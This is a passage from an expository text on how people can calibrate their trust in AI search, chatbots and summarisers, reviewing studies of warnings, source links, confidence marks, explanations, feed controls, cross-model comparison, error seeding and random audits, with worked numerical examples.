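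A driver who follows a route from an app finds out within the hour whether the road was closed. If he asks a chatbot how to invest for retirement, he may not find out for twenty years whether the advice was good. By then he will have forgotten what it said, the company will have replaced the model many times, and he won't know whether to blame the advice or the economy. Slow feedback also gives a user few results to learn from, and Li and colleagues' task shows that measuring even a 10-point difference takes many results.

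People often get feedback only on answers they already doubted, because those are the ones they check. Suppose an accountant asks an AI tool 1,000 tax questions in a year, and the tool gets 100 wrong. She doubts 40 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones, looks up all 130, and accepts the rest.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted and checked | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Accepted unchecked | 60 | 810 | 870 |
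| All answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Her checks can mislead her in either direction. If she treats them as typical of all the answers, she will estimate the error rate at

40 / 130 = 31%

which is three times too high, because she checked the answers most likely to be wrong. If she instead assumes that every unchecked answer was right, her estimate will be

40 / 1,000 = 4%

which is less than half the true rate of 10%. The second mistake can also reinforce itself. If she decides that 4% is low enough to check half as often, she will find about 20 errors the next year and conclude that the rate has fallen to 2%, although the tool hasn't changed.

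She can correct the estimate by also checking a random tenth of the answers she accepted. Among those 87 answers she would find about 6 errors, which implies about 60 among all 870. Adding the 40 she had already found gives 100 errors in 1,000, or 10%. Chance will shift this figure by about 2.5 points either way in a typical year, but the method isn't biased towards trust or doubt.

If the accountant asks the same tool whether its answer was correct, whatever caused the first mistake can easily cause a second. The tool's agreement with her own opinion is also worthless as evidence if she formed that opinion by reading the tool's earlier answers. A letter from the tax authority is much better evidence because its contents don't depend on what the tool told her.

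### What feedback and training improve

To test whether feedback helps, Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with another 126 people. They told participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each of the first ten photographs, they also told participants whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the ten, how accurate the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly, compared with just over a quarter in the original experiment. Ten photographs are too few to learn this from results alone, so most of the improvement probably came from being told at the start.

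Knowing about the miscalibration did not make people's decisions more accurate. With the overconfident AI, the rate at which they followed wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%. But they also rejected more of its right advice, and the overall benefit of having the AI was about the same as without that knowledge. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in criterion with little gain in sensitivity. Users of the underconfident AI still rejected too much good advice after learning that the AI's stated confidence was too low.

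One reason is that participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its percentages, although the answers were as accurate as in the well-calibrated group. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked specificity. The researchers' warning may have contributed to this. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A participant who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average stated confidence of 80% would have expected it to be right 60% of the time, below the 65% people managed alone. A more useful warning would have given the size of the correction, such as "subtract 10 points".

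People can also become better judges of their own work when they know how others will judge it. In Mattes and Pieschl's experiment, participants wrote two more explanations after seeing the marking guide, and their ratings became more accurate both with and without the internet. They had apparently overestimated themselves earlier partly because their idea of a good explanation differed from the guide's. A chatbot user might similarly be satisfied with an answer that an expert would consider incomplete.

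Other attempts have had less effect. The bonus in Fernandes and colleagues' second study didn't eliminate overestimation, probably because participants, however motivated, had no feedback to show them which answers were wrong. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, learners received feedback on how they had used AI while practising. This led them to hand less of the work to the AI but did not make their predictions of their test scores more accurate, perhaps because those predictions were already close.

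Little evidence shows how long any improvement in trust calibration lasts. Li and colleagues gave participants the 30 final photographs in the same session as the feedback, and Mattes and Pieschl's participants used the marking guide right after seeing it. To measure how quickly the benefit fades, researchers would have to test people again after several weeks of ordinary use, and once more after the AI is updated.

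## Labels, sources, warnings and prompts to check

Few people get training in how far to trust a particular filter. Designers can instead show help on the screen while people read an answer. The usual features are labels, sources, warnings and prompts to check, which differ in how much they reveal about that answer.

| Feature | What it shows the reader | Errors it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | A machine wrote or chose this | None in particular |
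| General warning | Answers can be wrong | None in particular |
| Source link | A page that may support the answer | Commissions, if the reader opens the page |
| Mark of doubt | Which claims the model is unsure of | Commissions the model is unsure of |
| Explanation | Reasons for the answer | Commissions with visibly bad reasons |
| Prompt to think or check | Nothing new about the answer | Whatever the reader then finds |

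Most of these features do little about what a filter leaves out. For example, a designer can colour a doubtful sentence red only if the filter shows that sentence.

### Labels and general warnings

A label helps only people who notice it. In Xu, Dash and colleagues' experiment with mock search pages, about a fifth of participants were wrong about whether their page had contained an AI summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to remove every AI Overview from some people's Google results for two weeks. About 42% of these people's searches would have shown an Overview, yet more than 95% of the people said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Many users apparently pay little attention to whether an AI answer is on the page, although it is harder to notice something disappearing than appearing.

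People seem to be more careful with a text when they know a machine wrote it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some saw them presented as AI answers, while others saw the same information as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the AI version less and were less willing to share it. The trust result is not very secure, because it was the only one whose significance changed in one of the researchers' statistical checks. A label applies to the whole text, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one sentence more than another.

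A warning under every answer has the same weakness, which a calculation with odds makes clear. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, so the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 19. When a user sees a warning, she should multiply those odds by

likelihood ratio = chance of a warning if the answer is wrong / chance of a warning if it is right

A warning that appears under every answer appears under 100% of the wrong answers and 100% of the right ones, so seeing it leaves the odds that an answer is wrong at 1 to 19. Someone who stops reading the warning after the first day therefore loses no information. The warning may still help a new user who assumed the chatbot was never wrong, though "about 1 answer in 20 is wrong" would help her more than "answers may be wrong".

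*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases that each fitted two diagnoses. They then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT by the researchers, for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the others.

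The paper's title overstates its evidence. The students rarely took the advice even without a warning, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The estimate is also so statistically uncertain that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a student changing her diagnosis. Because the cases were ambiguous, such a change wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Other trials don't settle the question. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people how much a disclaimer had influenced them, and found no significant difference between small, bold and banner disclaimers. But people gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are a poor measure of what disclaimers do. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), by contrast, found that a disclaimer about relying on AI made people less likely to adopt the AI's figure outright when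 they estimated numbers with its help. The study also used questions from a law school admission test, and it cautions that results from one task may not apply to another.

In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that dropping medical disclaimers may be one way for companies to gain users' trust and increase usage. If that is their reason, they expect disclaimers to have some effect on users.

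### How often people open the sources

Google's AI Overviews link to web pages, but few people click the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On visits to results pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary 1% of the time and an ordinary result 8% of the time. On visits to pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result 15% of the time. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, and people may click less on those anyway.

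Agarwal and Sen's experiment removes this doubt because they randomly assigned who saw Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For 374 others, the extension removed each Overview and moved the remaining results up. It also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, so the researchers could compare the two groups on searches that would normally show one.

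| Searches for which Google offered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, without adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

When Google offered no Overview for a search, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts most of them. In a later article with slightly updated figures, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks.

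The experiment supports premise 3 of the argument for pessimism, that filters make comparison rarer, in a way that surveys of people's habits couldn't. It suggests that about 18 more of every 100 searches with an Overview would have led to an outside website if the Overview hadn't been there.

Not all of those 18 visits would have exposed an error. People who open a website when there is no Overview are looking for an answer rather than checking one, and someone shown a correct Overview may have lost nothing by skipping the website. The experiment measured clicks, not whether people ended up with true beliefs. Both groups were about equally satisfied with Google and rated its information quality equally highly, but people who don't notice errors would give the same ratings whether or not the Overviews contained any.

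The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. This group's searches ended without a click on an outside website 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the control group. This comparison is less reliable because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or bypassed the extension.

### What links do for people who have them

In one study of shared conversations, chatbots appealed to authority far more often than they gave a link the reader could open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed conversations that users had shared publicly or donated to research, including 368,644 answers that contained something checkable and received a reply from the user. Software found language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, such as "studies show", in 31.9% of these answers, but a written web address in only 1.3%. The software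 was right about such language roughly two-thirds of the time, so the true share may be nearer 21%. Some links may also have disappeared when people saved the conversations.

Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that some people checked every answer and others none. The conversations don't show whether the doubts were justified, or whether users who said nothing had checked elsewhere.

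Links can increase trust even if they are worthless. Li and Aral showed the same people valid links with some answers and broken or invented ones with others, and both kinds raised trust by about the same amount. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had a more encouraging result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. When the answers came with clickable sources, people relied more on the right answers and less on the wrong ones.

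Differences between the two tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. Kim and colleagues' participants had to decide on an answer, so they had a reason to open a source. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted a text about a subject such as gun control, which people could answer without opening a source. To someone who doesn't open it, a link is mainly a sign that support exists. That sign can be misleading, since Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews found that even respected sites often don't support the claims that cite them.

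Even a reader who opens every link will mostly find errors in what an Overview says, not in what it leaves out. Suppose an Overview says that traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, relieves lower back pain, and links to a clinic's page. She can check whether the page supports this by searching it for the word "traction". But if the Overview left out a review of medical trials that found no benefit, the clinic's page may well leave it out too, and no link leads to the review.

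A link reveals an omission only if the missing fact is on the linked page and the reader comes across it. Readers are quite likely to see a qualification that is right beside the claim, such as an age limit. If the fact is equally likely to be in any of the page's 20 paragraphs, a reader who looks at only one has a 5% chance of finding it.

### Marks of doubt

Marking doubtful claims shows readers which ones to check first. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for such marks, from two experiments on shopping for cars.

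In the first, 90 people imagined running a delivery service in a city. For each of five pairs of SUVs, they tried to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, while 51 used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in text without links. The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tended to give this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task asked for the space with the seats down.

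| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |

The tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer on the fifth choice, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them went back to ask about a particular car or measurement. So *d*, the share of errors that users notice, was zero. Both groups rated their tools about equally reliable at the end, so the AI's users apparently never found out that it had misled them.

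The way people asked affected whether they got the right answer. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the whole question. The 11 people who split the question into four or more queries all got the right answer.

The second experiment tested coloured marks on numbers. Another 120 people made three choices with an AI search tool. The tool was built on GPT-3 this time because the researchers needed the probability the model gave to each number. One group saw plain text, another saw numbers in red if their probability was 50% or less, and a third group saw those numbers in red and the rest in green. The first two choices were easy, and the tool's first answer on the third choice was likely to be wrong.

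On the third choice, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks. The marks made people look again. The table shows how many of the people who began by asking for the whole comparison went on to ask a useful follow-up question.

| | Second choice (answer usually right) | Third choice (answer usually wrong) |
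|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Coloured marks | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

People who saw marks were more than twice as likely to ask again when the answer was wrong as when it was right, while people who saw plain text were no more likely to. The marks seem to have helped people tell wrong answers from right ones, because general suspicion would have led them to ask again more often on both choices. But about half of the people with marks still didn't ask again on the third choice.

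The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third choice, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. Outside the experiment, the tool may well repeat its mistake, so asking again may help less.

Both experiments also used models from 2023 or earlier. Current AI search tools look up web pages and make fewer such mistakes, so the 26% and 47% are not estimates of how people would do today. Users' ability to notice unmarked errors may have changed less. In Yazan and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people were still no more likely to open a website when a chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

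### When the marks are wrong

Spatharioti and colleagues made the marks match the errors. A real system would have to predict its own errors, and the probability a model gives to its next word is only a rough guide to them. A model may split the probability between "roughly" and "about" when either word would do, and give a very high probability to a popular misconception. Spatharioti and colleagues mention an earlier study of programmers in which marks based on how likely people were to edit a piece of code worked better than marks based on the model's probabilities.

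Marks can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a system marks 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.

| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Unmarked | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |

Most of the 135 marked claims are true, but a reader who checks only those can find up to 40 of the 50 errors. Checking 135 claims at random would find about 7.

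The danger is that she may treat unmarked claims as safe. Suppose that without marks she catches 30% of errors. With them, she catches 90% of the marked errors but only 10% of the others, because she has stopped looking. If the system marks a share *r* of the errors, she catches more than before when

*r* × 90% + (1 − *r*) × 10% > 30%

which means that *r* must be above 25%. Below that, the marks leave her worse off, and the errors that get past her are the ones the model was most sure about.

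A red mark on a true sentence could plausibly do a different kind of harm by lowering readers' trust in it. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports a similar effect from ChatGPT's fact-checks in an experiment with 2,159 people. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment with photographs of cities, people followed more wrong advice when the AI overstated its confidence, so a green mark on a false number could be worse than no mark. Red marks alone did almost as well as red and green together in the car experiment, so designers could leave out the green with little loss.

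Li and Aral found that coloured marks lowered trust in AI answers, whether the marks showed only low confidence or both high and low confidence. People also clicked less and spent less time on marked answers, so some may have dismissed the whole answer instead of checking the doubtful parts. Li and Aral measured trust in whole answers, so their results can't show whether people doubted the right sentences.

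Hedges in AI answers seem to have little effect in ordinary use. In Biswas and Lin's conversations, hedging phrases were associated with only about a 10% increase in requests for evidence, relative to carrying on. However, people could have doubted the answer silently or looked it up elsewhere.

### Explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer without being asked. These reasons present the answer as correct and don't necessarily reflect how the model produced it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

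Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and these were an exception. People relied less on wrong answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. A longer answer gives an error more chances to show, which counts a little against premise 2, that fluent output gives few clues. But this clue will become rarer if models contradict themselves less while still making mistakes.

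An explanation is more useful when it makes an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Reliance also depended on how much money was at stake. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, which is similar to the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile.

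By this account, an explanation helps by making an answer easier to check. If a chatbot says that a loan will cost £1,240 in interest and lists the twelve monthly payments, a borrower can add them up in a minute. Three paragraphs about how interest works would sound helpful but would not help her check the figure. For a claim about a foreign election, she would need a source, because each reason the chatbot gives is another claim to check.

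Some explanations describe how a filter works in general rather than explain one answer. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's description of how its AI search works. On average it had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The text mentioned drawbacks as well as advantages, but it said that high-quality web results reduce mistakes. A description of the topics on which the system most often fails might have had a different effect.

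### Prompts to think

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three versions in *To trust or to think* (2021). Depending on the version, people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't.

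Other studies also suggest that it helps to start with one's own view of the problem. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants did so unprompted when they used a flat map to find coffee machines, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions than with the X-ray view. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a chatbot with planted errors for quizzes, article summaries and travel plans. Those who accepted the fewest errors read the task carefully, while those who accepted the most errors often skipped this step and pasted in whole paragraphs from the chatbot. But careful people may be better at both reading the task and noticing errors. And a person who asks a chatbot about something entirely new to her has no view of her own to start from.

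In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler prompt from a chatbot they called a copilot. It asked users how they might judge a source and suggested strategies such as comparing several websites, but wouldn't answer their questions. Each of the 261 participants searched for the answer to one medical question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group had ordinary search results. A second group also had an AI Overview that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer, and a third had the same kind of Overview plus the copilot.

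| | Links only | Wrong Overview | Wrong Overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Average confidence out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong Overview considerably reduced accuracy. People who saw it without the copilot answered a yes-or-no question correctly less than half the time, but were about as confident as people who saw only links.

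The copilot may have helped a little. The group that had it did 9 points better than the group with only the wrong Overview, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse to 24 points better. Bink and colleagues say the copilot group matched the group with links only, because the difference did not meet their strict standard for significance. "Matched" overstates the similarity, since the two groups were 14 points apart.

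Almost everyone who had the copilot used it, and in many conversations participants thought seriously about which sources to trust. One wrote, "It made me question myself, which was good." But the conversations averaged three minutes in a study that the researchers expected to take seven, and people who talked to the copilot first went on to open fewer results, so discussing how to check seems to have replaced some of the checking.

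Opening results probably mattered, because across all groups 62% of people who opened one answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Part of that gap comes from the group with links only, which opened the most results and saw no wrong Overview. The copilot also had no access to what people had searched for or found, so it could respond only to what they told it. Several participants found it tiresome, and one complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". The study lasted one session, so it didn't test whether people searched more carefully later.

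### Whether the effort is worth it

The copilot's results support a general objection to making filters visible. People use filters to save effort, but every label, link and question requires some effort. If designers put these features everywhere, people will learn to ignore them.

This is largely true of features that are the same for every answer. A permanent warning can't show which answer to doubt, and a copilot that questions people about every search takes up their time even when the answer is correct. Biswas and Lin likewise note that cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance but require more effort.

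Features that single out a few doubtful claims are easier to defend. In the earlier example of a shop's opening hours, a two-minute check saves time on average only when the chance of an error is above about 7.4%. If 5% of such answers are wrong, it isn't worth checking them all. With marks as accurate as those in the table above, 30% of the marked answers are wrong, so checking one takes 2 minutes and saves an average of 8. It is worth checking those and leaving the rest unchecked.

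Users can also do some of the checking in the time the filter saves. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, AI search saved people almost two minutes per choice compared with ordinary search. A user could spend half a minute on a second query about a red number and still finish sooner.

But marks become less useful as a filter improves, for the same reason that most marks were wrong in the earlier example of fabricated quotations. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, while the system still marks 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers, it now marks 8 wrong and 99 right, so only 7.5% of the marked answers are wrong. Checking a marked answer is then barely worth the two minutes, and users can reasonably begin to ignore the marks. To keep the marks as informative as before, the designers would have to cut the share of right answers the system marks from 10% to about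 2%.

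## User controls, second views and tests of the filter

Marks of doubt cover only the errors that a filter can predict. People can look for other errors by changing what the filter does, checking the original material, or testing the filter. Large platforms already offer some tools for this. Researchers have tested others on small groups or in other kinds of work, and several are only proposals.

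### Feeds that users can adjust

In 2017, researchers at the MIT Media Lab released Gobo, a free tool that gathered a person's Facebook and Twitter posts and let her filter them with sliders. One slider set how rude the posts could be, and another how wide a range of political views she saw. Gobo also showed which posts her settings had hidden and why. In *Gobo* (2019), Bhargava, Chung and colleagues report that they put the tool into public use and surveyed users about their impressions of it. The survey didn't measure calibration.

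The list of hidden posts matters more for calibration than the sliders do. The woman with migraine couldn't tell whether her filter had left out 32 reports, but with a list like Gobo's she could have counted them and read a few at random. However, Gobo could list only the posts it received, so a post held back by a platform appeared in neither the feed nor the list.

Another approach is to let outside services do the ranking. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can build a feed for others to choose, and people have built tens of thousands. Because these feeds draw on the same pool of posts, a user can compare two of them and see what one leaves out. But a feed's maker doesn't have to publish the rule behind it.

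Newer tools take instructions in plain language. In December 2025, Instagram began showing some users the topics its software had linked to them and let them type in what they wanted more or less of. A research system called Bonsai builds a whole Bluesky feed from a written description. In *Bonsai* (2025), El Malki and colleagues tested it with 15 people. Participants found new material and got rid of posts they considered irrelevant or toxic, but using the system took more effort than they were used to.

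A control can also do less than its label suggests. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, while "dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%. A user who presses "not interested" can't easily tell an 11% reduction from chance. YouTube may have changed the buttons since 2022.

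Few published figures show how many people use such controls. In a 2018 Pew survey, 37% of American Facebook users said they had deliberately tried, by any method, to change what their feed showed. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the European Commission still lacked good data in August 2025, when it invited bids for research on how often people use these options. Fabbri leaves open whether people would use better controls if they had them.

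### Whether controls correct a slant or entrench it

A control does what the user asks, so it corrects a slant only if the user knows about the slant and wants less of it. The man with the burglary stories might ask his feed for "more about safety in my neighbourhood" and get even more stories about break-ins. He would need to ask for burglary figures instead, which he has no reason to do if he already feels well informed.

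Studies of search give the best evidence on this point, because every query is an instruction in the user's own words. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. People tended to search with words that fitted what they already believed, such as "caffeine risks" if they thought coffee was unhealthy, and the results gave them little reason to change their minds. When the search tool returned broader results for the same narrow queries, people revised their beliefs more.

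AI summaries also change with the wording of the query. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, collected Google's results for a week in January 2026. They compared neutral queries with ones a believer in a conspiracy theory might type, such as "15 minute city segregation" in place of "15-minute cities", the name of a plan for walkable neighbourhoods. The two kinds of query produced notably different summaries. Most summaries for the believers' queries rejected the theory, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the AI Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

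The study covers only two topics. On the older one, the belief that aircraft trails are secret weather control, the summaries rarely mentioned the theory. Google told the news site The Conversation that its Overviews aim to match web content to the words in a query. A user would want a plain-language control to follow their words in the same way, so a loaded instruction is likely to produce a biased selection.

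A setting that doesn't depend on the user's opinions avoids this problem. For example, a feed could fill one place in twenty with a post drawn at random from everything it might have shown. This is only a proposal, and many of the random posts would be dull. But someone who sees 100 posts a day would get 35 random ones a week, enough to notice that most posts about her city have nothing to do with crime.

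### An unfiltered view one step away

A second view lets the user switch the filter off for a moment, and many products have one. Social networks offer a "show original" button under translated posts, Google has an option that lists only web links, and some feeds have a version in date order.

Such a switch helps mainly by making checks faster. When checking a shop's opening hours took two minutes, it was worth doing only if the error rate was above about 7.4%. If one tap showed the same line on the shop's own page and cut the check to ten seconds, checking would be worthwhile above about 0.6%. The original has to appear in the same place as the filtered version, because much of the checking time is spent finding the right passage. In augmented reality, the equivalent is a button that hides every overlay while the wearer holds it down.

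Turning the filter off doesn't necessarily improve what people see. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed in date order for three months. These users saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. A ranked feed can leave out rubbish as well as useful posts, so the date-order feed is better as a sample for judging the filter than as a replacement for it. Users could learn a good deal by looking at it for a few minutes a month.

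### Several models' outputs side by side

When users can't see the unfiltered source, a second filter's output may be the best comparison available. Blind people already compare image descriptions from different apps, but this is slow. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a prototype that automates this by collecting several AI descriptions of the same picture and presenting the differences between them.

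Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested this prototype. They identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with it as with a single description, and 14 of them preferred it. They also judged the models less reliable, which makes their trust more accurate only if they had trusted the models too much before. The ratio doesn't show how many unreliable claims they still missed.

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The table compares a pair whose errors are unrelated with a pair where each model also fails on 70% of the questions the other gets wrong.

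| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 87% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 6% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.7% | 4.6% |

An answer from one model has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a second model gives the same answer, that chance falls to 0.7% when the two models' errors are unrelated, but only to 4.6% when they share errors. If the two answers come from products that run on the same model and always agree, the chance stays at 10%.

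Real models do share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. One likely reason is that models learn from much of the same text, so a popular misconception can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

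Disagreement remains useful even for the pair with shared errors. The two models disagree on 8.8% of questions, and the first model is wrong in about two-thirds of those cases. A user who checks only the disagreements would find 58% of the first model's errors. Side-by-side outputs can also show what a filter left out, which most other features can't. If one description of a living room mentions a cable across the floor and the other doesn't, the listener knows to feel for it.

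### Planted errors

Airports in many countries use a system called threat image projection to test directly whether security screeners notice threats. Software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or lets the bag pass, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. The system measures each screener's detection rate and gives screeners immediate feedback.

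It also makes threats seem less rare, which should counter the prevalence effect. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. But short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better response criterion when targets became rare again.

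A summariser could also plant errors. For example, it could change one number in a summary and reveal the change as soon as the reader has finished. This is still a proposal, but it would let a user measure *d*, the share of errors she notices, which she otherwise doesn't know. Programmers have long used the same method, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults remain in their code.

Suppose the tool plants 20 errors among 400 summaries, and the reader catches 5 of them, so her *d* is about 25%. She also notices 3 real errors. The estimated number of real errors is

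3 / 0.25 = 12

or 3% of the summaries. The estimate is rough, because catching 5 of 20 is compatible with a true *d* anywhere from about 9% to 49%. It also assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If she catches only a tenth of the real ones, there are about 30 of them.

Planting enough errors to keep a reader alert would have much greater drawbacks. The earlier reader had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2, and 2% of the sentences in her summaries were false. At her best criterion, she caught 17% of the false sentences. If planted errors raised the share of false sentences to 10%, her best criterion would fall from 1.95 to 1.10, and she would catch 46%. Per 1,000 genuine sentences, she would find about six more of the 20 real errors. But she would also object to 18 true sentences instead of 2, and the tool would have to plant 89 false ones.

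A fictional gun in an X-ray image harms nobody, but the experiments on misleading summaries suggest that a planted falsehood may stay in the reader's memory even after a correction. A summariser should therefore plant errors rarely and only with the reader's consent, mostly to measure how often she notices them. Planting them in a separate practice session would be safer still.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training leads people to check its advice more. In a simulated control room, an automated aid diagnosed faults, and the 24 participants could check each diagnosis by looking up readings. The aid failed for some of them during training, and they later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify its advice than the others did. Participants in general still checked too little,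 and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little.

To train with deliberate failures, users of a filter might read ten summaries, three of which contain typical mistakes, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person or a missing age limit. They would learn that these errors happen and what they look like. They would need to repeat the training after major updates because a new model may make different mistakes.

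### Periods of unaided work

People also watch a machine more carefully after doing its job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation much like the one from the 1993 study of complacency. In every group, participants caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over, and the benefit continued in later parts of the experiment.

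The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last for weeks. It also doesn't show why a period of manual work helped. The manual work may have revived people's attention or reminded them what a fault looks like.

A summariser could hold back its summary of one article a week until the reader has written down the three points she considers most important. Comparing her list with the summary might reveal an omission, since she would have decided what mattered before seeing the summary. It would also show her how well she can pick out what matters without help. This is only a proposal. If the article takes ten minutes to read and the list two minutes to write, the exercise would take about ten hours a year.

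### Random audits of a summariser

Checking a random sample of a filter's output measures its error rate more directly than any of these methods. The design below is a proposal for how a summariser could organise such checks for its users.

1. Before the user reads a summary, the software decides at random whether to audit it. She can't then choose only the summaries she doubts.
2. For each audited summary, it takes her through the sentences one by one, with the matching passage of the article beside each.
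3. It then shows her a few randomly chosen paragraphs of the article and asks whether the summary left out anything important from them. This step looks for omissions.
4. It keeps a running error rate for each kind of error and each topic, and starts again when the model changes.

Suppose someone reads ten summaries a day, each of which saves her four minutes, and the software picks one in 50 for her to audit. At six minutes each, her 73 audits a year would take a little over seven hours, or about 3% of the more than 240 hours the summaries would save her.

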